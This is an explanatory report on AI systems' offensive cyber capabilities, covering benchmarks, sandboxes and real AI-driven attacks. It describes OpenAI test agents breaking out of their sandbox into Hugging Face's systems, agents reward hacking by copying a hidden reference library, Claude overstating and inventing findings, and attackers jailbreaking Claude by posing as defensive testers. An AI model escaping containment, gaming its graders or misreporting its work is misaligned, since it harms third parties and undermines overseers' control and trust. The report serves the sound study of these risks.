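# AI systems' cyber capabilities and the risk of autonomous agents escaping containment

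## Models, agents and test environments: the background

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and researchers worry about two risks they pose to computer security. People can use the models to attack computer systems, or have the models carry out much of an attack for them. Models that work as autonomous agents, with tools and a goal but little supervision, may also act outside the limits their operators set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the science, covers these risks separately, with cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. An incident in July 2026 involved both a cyberattack and a loss of control, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

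### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the huge set of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts that knowledge to answering questions, writing code or following instructions.

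On its own, such a model cannot open a file or visit a website. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools such as a command line, a browser and a place to keep notes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, describes the design as a loop. Someone states a goal in plain language. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model reasons about that output and makes its next request. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is complete or reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

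An agent asked to repair a crashing program runs it, reads the error message, opens the file named in the message, changes a line and runs the program again. If the program now crashes somewhere else, the agent repeats the process. Nobody wrote out that sequence beforehand, whereas in what Schluntz and Zhang call a workflow, programmers fix the path in advance. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Breaking into a computer is one such problem. They also warn that errors can compound over a long run, so developers should test agents extensively in isolated environments.

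The loop also determines what an agent can affect. The model only produces text, which the scaffold turns into actions using the files, network connections and passwords the operator has made available, plus anything else the agent obtains along the way.

### Rewards for finished tasks

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at finishing tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program, since a computer can check whether an answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Such a grader often checks only the result, not how the model reached it.

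Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from about a decade ago, in which an agent learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could collect the same targets repeatedly for points, and it never finished the course.

The hacks of recent models look more like cheating in an exam. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. A weakness in the set-up let the agent access the hidden copy itself, and it pasted the contents into its submission. The submission matched, so the agent earned the reward, and training made that sort of behaviour more likely. Most reward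 hacks are more ordinary, such as looking up the answer on a public website. OpenAI points out that reward hacks can be hard to distinguish from legitimate solutions, because people often want an agent to find clever shortcuts.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, calls the general pattern "genie behavior", in which a wish is granted by unexpected and sometimes harmful means. The comparison fits the outcome better than the cause. Genies in stories often twist wishes on purpose, but reward hacking can arise without ill will when a model is trained extensively to raise a score that leaves something out.

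An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from a correct reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

### The parts of a break-in

Suppose a dental practice's online booking software contains a programming mistake that makes it reveal private records when it receives a certain kind of malformed request. That mistake is a vulnerability, and a working way to abuse it is an exploit. If the company that makes the software does not yet know about the mistake, it is a zero-day, and the practice has no fix to install. The receptionist's password is a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer, including the digital keys that programs use with one another. Privilege is what an account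 is allowed to do. The receptionist's account can read the appointment diary, while the administrator's can install software, open every file and create new accounts.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), uses "vulnerability" more broadly, to include useful features that an attacker can misuse and human error such as an easily guessed password. Many attackers can rely on these and never need a zero-day. In 2016, a single zero-day could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and mainly the more capable and better-funded attackers used them. Once a flaw became public, others would build reusable tools for it, and the attack became cheap. Much of the worry about AI models is that they might make zero-day attacks cheap before the flaws become public.

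An attack on the dental practice would have several stages. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which booking software the practice uses and who works there, often from public web pages and social media. The attacker might then get in by using an exploit against the booking page, or by social engineering, which means tricking people, for example with a convincing email that gets the receptionist to give away her password. Her account does not give access to the patient files, so the attacker looks for a route from an ordinary account to an administrator's and from one machine to the others. The NCSC calls an administrator's account the attacker's "Holy Grail". Finally, the attacker copies the records, diverts payments or wipes the computers, and perhaps removes the traces or leaves a way back in.

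The NCSC's model of an attack has four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The NCSC notes that persistent attackers go through them repeatedly, probing for weaknesses that bring them closer to their goal. Agents also work by trying something, reading the response and trying again, which helps to explain why hacking suits them so well. But every stage must succeed, so defenders can stop an attack at any of them. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in code may still fail to get from the first machine it breaches to the last.

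Testers use two main kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, which proves that it got in. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can follow an attack from first access to final goal. The formats can overlap because an agent on a range may have to get through several connected networks to reach one flag.

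### Why the tests run without safeguards

Developers test models for dangerous skills to find out what protections each one needs before release. Outside organisations do this testing too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, tests frontier models for skills in cyber security, chemistry and biology, and for the ability to work without human help. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled human. AISI has adopted this method for its cyber tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

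One of the protections is the cyber classifier, a filter around a released model that blocks requests or actions judged dangerous for computer security. The filter is separate from the model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic, both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that when a Fable user makes a risky cyber request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Testing Fable's hacking skill through its public interface would therefore reveal much more about the filter and Opus than about Fable.

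So testers switch the classifiers off. OpenAI runs its cyber evaluations without them to estimate the most a model can do, and AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, can also have them disabled. The maximum matters because some customers get the model with fewer classifiers, users look for ways around them, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without any oversight. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute also deliberately gave agents access to the open internet in its cyber range tests, because a capable human attacker would have it.

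A test of this kind measures capability, and OpenAI (2026) is right that it does not show how a model ordinarily behaves in public use. But developers, government testers and selected customers do run models with reduced safeguards, and the agents they run can affect other people's computers.

In July 2026, OpenAI and AISI were both testing GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber security, which means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to get that rating, and the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions in response.

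### What a sandbox is for

With the filters off, a sandbox has to keep the agent's actions away from real systems. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The model's commands run inside the sandbox, which restricts which code can run and whether its effects can spread.

A completely sealed sandbox would be of little use, but each opening is a place where containment may fail. Agents need a command line and a programming language, and they often need to install extra software, which normally comes from the internet. OpenAI kept an internal store of software packages so that agents could fetch what they needed without contacting outside sites directly. Some of its tests allowed limited web access and others allowed none. AISI's sandbox kept agents away from the institute's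 other computers but left the internet open. Two organisations can therefore both report running a test "in a sandbox" when their restrictions were quite different.

AISI now holds that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. This principle is unusually hard to meet in cyber tests, where the tester takes a model with strong hacking skills, removes its filters, tells it to break into something and gives it plenty of time. Containment then depends almost entirely on the sandbox and the network rules around it, which have vulnerabilities like any other software.

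### Directed and undirected harm

Harm is directed when a person chooses the target and the purpose and uses a model for expertise or labour, even if the model does nearly all the work and the person makes only a few decisions. Harm is undirected when nobody chose the target and an agent with some other task attacks a system because doing so helps it reach its goal or raises its score. OpenAI describes agents that "take dangerous actions that no human directed", and AISI describes agents inside laboratories or with privileged access that go beyond what anyone authorised.

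The skills that get a criminal into a company's network, such as finding a flaw in a server or turning an ordinary account into an administrator's, can also get an AI agent out of a sandbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists conducting cyberattacks among the capabilities that could undermine human control of AI, alongside evading oversight and seizing money or computing power. Defenders need the same skills to find and repair flaws before anyone else finds them, so developers cannot train these skills out of models without weakening security.

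Directed and undirected harm differ in where the motive comes from, so they need different remedies. Against directed harm, developers can refuse requests, close accounts and limit who gets the strongest models. Those measures are aimed at suspicious customers. In undirected harm, the user may be an honest researcher, perhaps one of the developer's own staff, so the remedies are sandboxes, monitoring of what agents do, and training that makes agents less inclined to overstep.

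The line between directed and undirected harm is not always clear. A person might deliberately order a model to escape human control, a possibility that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes seriously. In a hacking test, a person orders an attack, but only on a practice target. If the agent goes on to attack a real company, the harm counts as undirected because no person chose that target.

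## What cyber capability means and what tests have found

### Assisting and conducting an operation

A model assists a cyber operation when a person runs the operation and uses the model to do more, or to work faster or better. Someone targeting the dental practice might plan the break-in themselves and ask a model only for a convincing email to the receptionist. A model conducts an operation when it carries out the stages itself. It finds the weak booking page, breaks in and reaches the patient files, while the person supplies little more than the goal. Many cases fall in between, such as an agent that carries out most of the stages while a person approves a few steps.

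Google has tested for the two separately, calling them "Cyber Uplift" and "Cyber Autonomy". The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises one assessment in which the model reached neither level but crossed an early-warning line for uplift. It is unsurprising that uplift came closer, since helping with part of an attack is easier than carrying out all of it.

Conduct is also easier to test. Testers give an agent a target, leave it alone and check whether it got in. To measure assistance properly, they would have to compare people working with and without a model. Google used eight challenges as a stand-in for this comparison, covering skills such as reconnaissance and tool development. Most published numbers therefore measure conduct, and they can miss a good deal of assistance. An agent that stops halfway to an exploit fails its test, but a skilled attacker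 could finish the exploit.

Capability means what a model can do once testers have removed the obstacles. It differs from willingness, and both differ from actual harm. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write exploits, and its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show that a model's capability can far exceed what users can access. GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 real vulnerabilities with OpenAI's filters off, but none with the filters on and an ordinary prompt. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond reconnaissance. Models sometimes refuse without a filter, as GPT-5.4 did on safety grounds in 36 of the tasks.

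A capable and willing model causes harm only if someone points it at a real target or it goes after one unprompted, and the target's defences then fail. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics made this point in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 had matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage, but it is weak evidence about capability because GPT-5.5 was released to the public with its filters on.

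### Where developers draw their lines

A capability threshold describes a skill, and a model that reaches it must have extra safeguards before release. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and testing the thresholds can be difficult.

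OpenAI has two main cyber levels. Its Preparedness Framework puts a model at "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The model might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A hardened target is one whose owners have added protections against attack. A model is "Critical", according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if it meets either of these conditions:

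- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

Both levels are mainly about conduct. They differ in how well defended the target is and whether the model has to come up with something new.

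OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026, and later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. In August it said it could not rule out Critical capability for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold.

In the most informative tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and standard research tools. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, or additional agents under its direction. In a test on a browser, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. This took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12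 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. In a test on a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

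Whether Astra is "Critical" therefore depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's experts describe only two hardened targets. Irregular's results cover many targets, but not the best-defended ones. The classification looks like a reasonable, cautious judgement, though no single test establishes it. OpenAI took it seriously enough to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

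Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures chemical and biological skills against named thresholds from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and reports cyber skills in a separate chapter. Anthropic restricts cyber use according to the request and the customer, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted get the looser safeguards of Mythos 5.1.

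For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind worked with experts to estimate what each step of a high-impact attack costs, then asked how far AI could reduce that cost. Its framework has an alert threshold below the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived record of Google's disclosures. An OpenAI "High" can't be equated with a Google alert or an Anthropic access tier, so models have to be compared on shared tests.

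### Single tasks and working exploits

Capture-the-flag tasks are the oldest of these tests, and they are now nearly too easy for the strongest models. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's collection. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later AISI comparison reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The gap between the top two is too small to show which is better. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test because its models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them, which testers call saturation.

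Some sets of challenges remain hard for AI models. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner et al., 2026) tested ten commercially available models on ten challenges and gave credit for partial progress. The best model completed only 35% of the checkpoints on average. The models did well on common types of challenge and worst on those that had an unusual way in or took a lot of work. Scores on familiar exercises may therefore overstate a model's ability.

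Capturing a flag also proves only that the agent got in, not how. Wang and colleagues designed ExploitGym to deal with this, using 898 vulnerabilities that had affected real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which may only crash the program. The agent has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that lets it run its own commands on the target and read a secret flag. A separate agent reads the record to check that the exploit used the intended flaw.

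For the main results, the researchers switched off the standard defences that modern systems use to make flaws harder to exploit. They then reran the tasks each model had succeeded at with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Exploits of the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
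| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its flags through a flaw other than the one it was assigned. Sometimes it or another agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, an agent concluded that the assigned flaw would not work and searched for another. Counting only flags captured through the assigned flaw allows a fair comparison between models, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the total is a better guide to danger.

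The defences stopped about seven in ten of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than eight in ten of GPT-5.5's. They also stopped every exploit by older models except three by GPT-5.4. Engineers built these protections over decades to defeat skilled humans, yet Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got past them dozens of times.

The two-hour limit understates the difference between models. When the researchers allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first half hour and then stalled at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws can lead to a full takeover. If 65% can, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those, compared with 17% of all the tasks.

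Developers benefit from impressive results, so it matters who ran the test. Academics designed ExploitGym, but its co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic collaborated on the Mythos Preview runs. A Claude model was the only judge of those runs. When checked against human experts, it judged 56 of 58 cases correctly and was too generous in the other two. The true figure for Mythos Preview may therefore be slightly under 157, though an error of that size would not change the ranking.

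Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra had scored 42.4% on ExploitGym by September. OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks, a limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and no time limit. In the original study in May, all the models together solved 239 tasks, or 27%, including the six-hour runs, but the two results are not directly comparable. The revised version also keeps the agent offline. In July, agents taking ExploitGym had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

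It is harder to rule out that a model remembers the flaws it is tested on. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that this is partly recall. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two zero-days. Astra could not have recalled these two flaws because they had not been published, so they are better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

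OpenAI also tested the models on software modelled on components of its internal systems, such as the proxies that control outgoing network traffic. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says it does not rely on these components alone and places further layers of isolation around them.

### Attacks on whole networks

Exploit tests start with a flaw and stop at one machine, while in a cyber range the agent also has to work out where to go next. AISI built one range for a 32-step attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", and another for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, called "Cooling Tower". AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 with different computing budgets, measured in tokens.

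With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the token budget to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Performance grew with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress. Increasing the budget took more money but no extra skill from the person running the agent. The best single run of the corporate attack reached step 22. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got beyond three.

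Models soon surpassed those results. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a test that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. By then, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

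A small improvement in an AI system's skill can greatly increase how often it completes long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps and the system succeeds at each one 95% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, that chance rises to 52%, nearly three times as high.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the success rate per step from the overall success rate. Three successes in ten attempts correspond to about 96.3% per step, and six in ten to about 98.4%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and an agent can often retry a step that failed. On the Cooling Tower range, the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in a section of ordinary office IT, before it reached the industrial equipment. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a difference between three successes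 and six could easily be luck.

The more serious objection is that AISI's ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The agent also started with access to the network. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has been given network access.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested agents under harsher conditions. The researchers built eight company-like networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had a simulated defender that watched for suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. A separate set of tasks contained 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Agents started with only the target's address and had up to two hours per run.

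GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems. On average it found and exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With more concrete hints, such as where the flaws were, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%, so much of the difficulty was in finding the flaws. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the web flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away.

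Liu and colleagues also describe how the agents failed. They spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. In one network, agents broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords they needed to reach the next machine. The agents could alter their tools when antivirus software removed them, but they repeatedly set off traps laid for intruders and left warnings in the logs, which would have given a human defender many chances to notice them.

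These scores date from June and do not include Mythos Preview or Astra. Irregular's later tests of Astra suggest that stealth still lags behind other skills. Astra succeeded in all its attempts at Irregular's short network-attack challenges but in only 52% of its attempts at those about evading detection.

Adding a defender can introduce a flaw into the test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an attacking agent that shared a host machine with the defending agent and read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for the attacker's target machines. Success achieved this way is weak evidence of how the agent would perform against a real company, where it would have no such file to read.

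### Time horizons

A cyber time horizon applies METR's method to security tasks, putting results from many tasks on a single scale. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length, in human expert time, at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, though the model itself may take much more or less time than that.

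In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the slower rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to just under three hours after one year and eight hours after two. At the faster rate, it would grow to nearly six hours after one year and more than 34 hours after two.

Two other research groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 on METR's software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Its figure since 2019 was 9.8 months. The groups used different tasks, and Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so their agreement makes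 the estimates more credible.

AISI's longest tasks are too easy to show the limits of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too when AISI removed the limit on tokens. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The results therefore give only a minimum for the models' ability, and estimates above that level are guesswork.

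### A jump or the existing trend

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above AISI's 4.7-month trend. AISI left open whether the results were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies because of its hacking skills, and some critics dismissed the restriction as a publicity move.

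Epoch AI, a research group, tried to settle the dispute by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the dispute arose because some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests that could not show a gap because models already scored close to the maximum.

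The index mostly covers writing exploits, and Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Companies that used it reported a surge of vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free usage for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software whose maintainers had already been using other AI tools.

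XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview independently, found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. XBOW was less impressed by the model's judgement, such as which commands it considered safe to run. It also found that GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money. A buyer comparing the two models at equal cost would have seen a much smaller improvement than the benchmarks showed.

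Later results make it hard to regard Mythos Preview as an isolated case. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs, and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, completed 37%. Astra reached 59% in September, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores are comparable between developers. The best scores rose a lot in five months, but unevenly, with modest gains from Anthropic's models after April and then a steep rise from OpenAI's. That pattern fits a fast trend with irregular steps at least as well as a single break in the trend. Percentages on one suite cannot show whether the doubling time has shortened again.

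Claude Opus 5 outperformed the earlier Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, even though Anthropic did not train it specifically for them. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in ability. Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. If that pattern holds, developers will produce models that are good at finding vulnerabilities even when they don't intend to.

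### The lag of open-weight models

All the leading models so far are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. An open-weight model's weights are public, so users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models on 70 single tasks and on its cyber ranges. On the single tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag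 of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even at release.

The open models were closer on separate skills than on long attacks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

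Price may matter as much as the lag. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but the cheaper model could be the better buy against many weakly protected targets.

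Neither open model had matched the April 2026 jump in cyber capability. If the same lag held from the announcement of Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will make the same jump.

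## Models in real attacks and real defence

Criminals and spies have used models against real targets, for tasks ranging from assisting an operation to conducting most of it. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* describes a June 2026 case in which an unknown attacker used commercial AI to build and test ways of getting past security software. The AI sped up the tool-building, but people ran the operation.

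Cases further along the scale are harder to place because investigators measure both the share of the work the model did and how many decisions people kept for themselves. A model can do nearly all the work in an attack while people still make every important decision.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that attackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

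The attackers built software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

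Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in this operation. People were still in charge of it. They chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

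There is good evidence that the campaign was automated. At its peak, it sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human operator could do by hand. The evidence about who was responsible is much weaker, because Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service and its published account gives no grounds for linking the campaign to the Chinese state.

Outside observers mostly doubted that "autonomous" was the right word. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* judged in December 2025 that fully autonomous attacks were still out of reach, partly because the attackers had to trick Claude into taking part. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

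The attackers relied mainly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic's later analysis, *attack navigator*, found that they had used about as many techniques as attackers the company rates as medium-risk. They differed from those attackers in using an agent to tie the techniques together.

A criminal soon did something similar without state backing. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached tax records, patient files and electoral infrastructure. The security firm Gambit reconstructed the campaign from material on the attacker's servers, according to Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*. The operator used Claude Code to break in and explore, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the results and set further tasks. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed From Assistant to Operator* (2026) reports 5,317 AI-executed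 commands in 34 sessions.

Trend Micro, another security company, matched the campaign to a group it already tracked. It counted six government bodies compromised in the first nine days, some of which had data stolen. Because two firms have examined the Mexican intrusions, the basic facts are better established than those of the 2025 espionage campaign.

### The operation against Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack on an Asian government. Dream would not name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream had found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files that the attackers' system had left behind.

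Tenable, which sells tools for finding security weaknesses, dates the operation to 1–4 July in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. The attacker combined two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, into a system that ran up to eight agents at a time. The agents started from one government portal and, over 12 waves, mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and took at least 2,564 personnel records.

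The agents did all of this without a zero-day, by reading public information about how the portal handled logins, guessing weak passwords and looking up known techniques in public databases as they went. They also reviewed sample code for flaws, but this led to no confirmed exploit.

The agents then turned to government suppliers, Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Reports differ on how far they got. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation "moved into" these organisations, but CyberScoop quotes Dream as describing the agents scanning for weaknesses. Scanning systems is much less serious than breaking into them, so the accounts and personnel records are the safer measure of harm.

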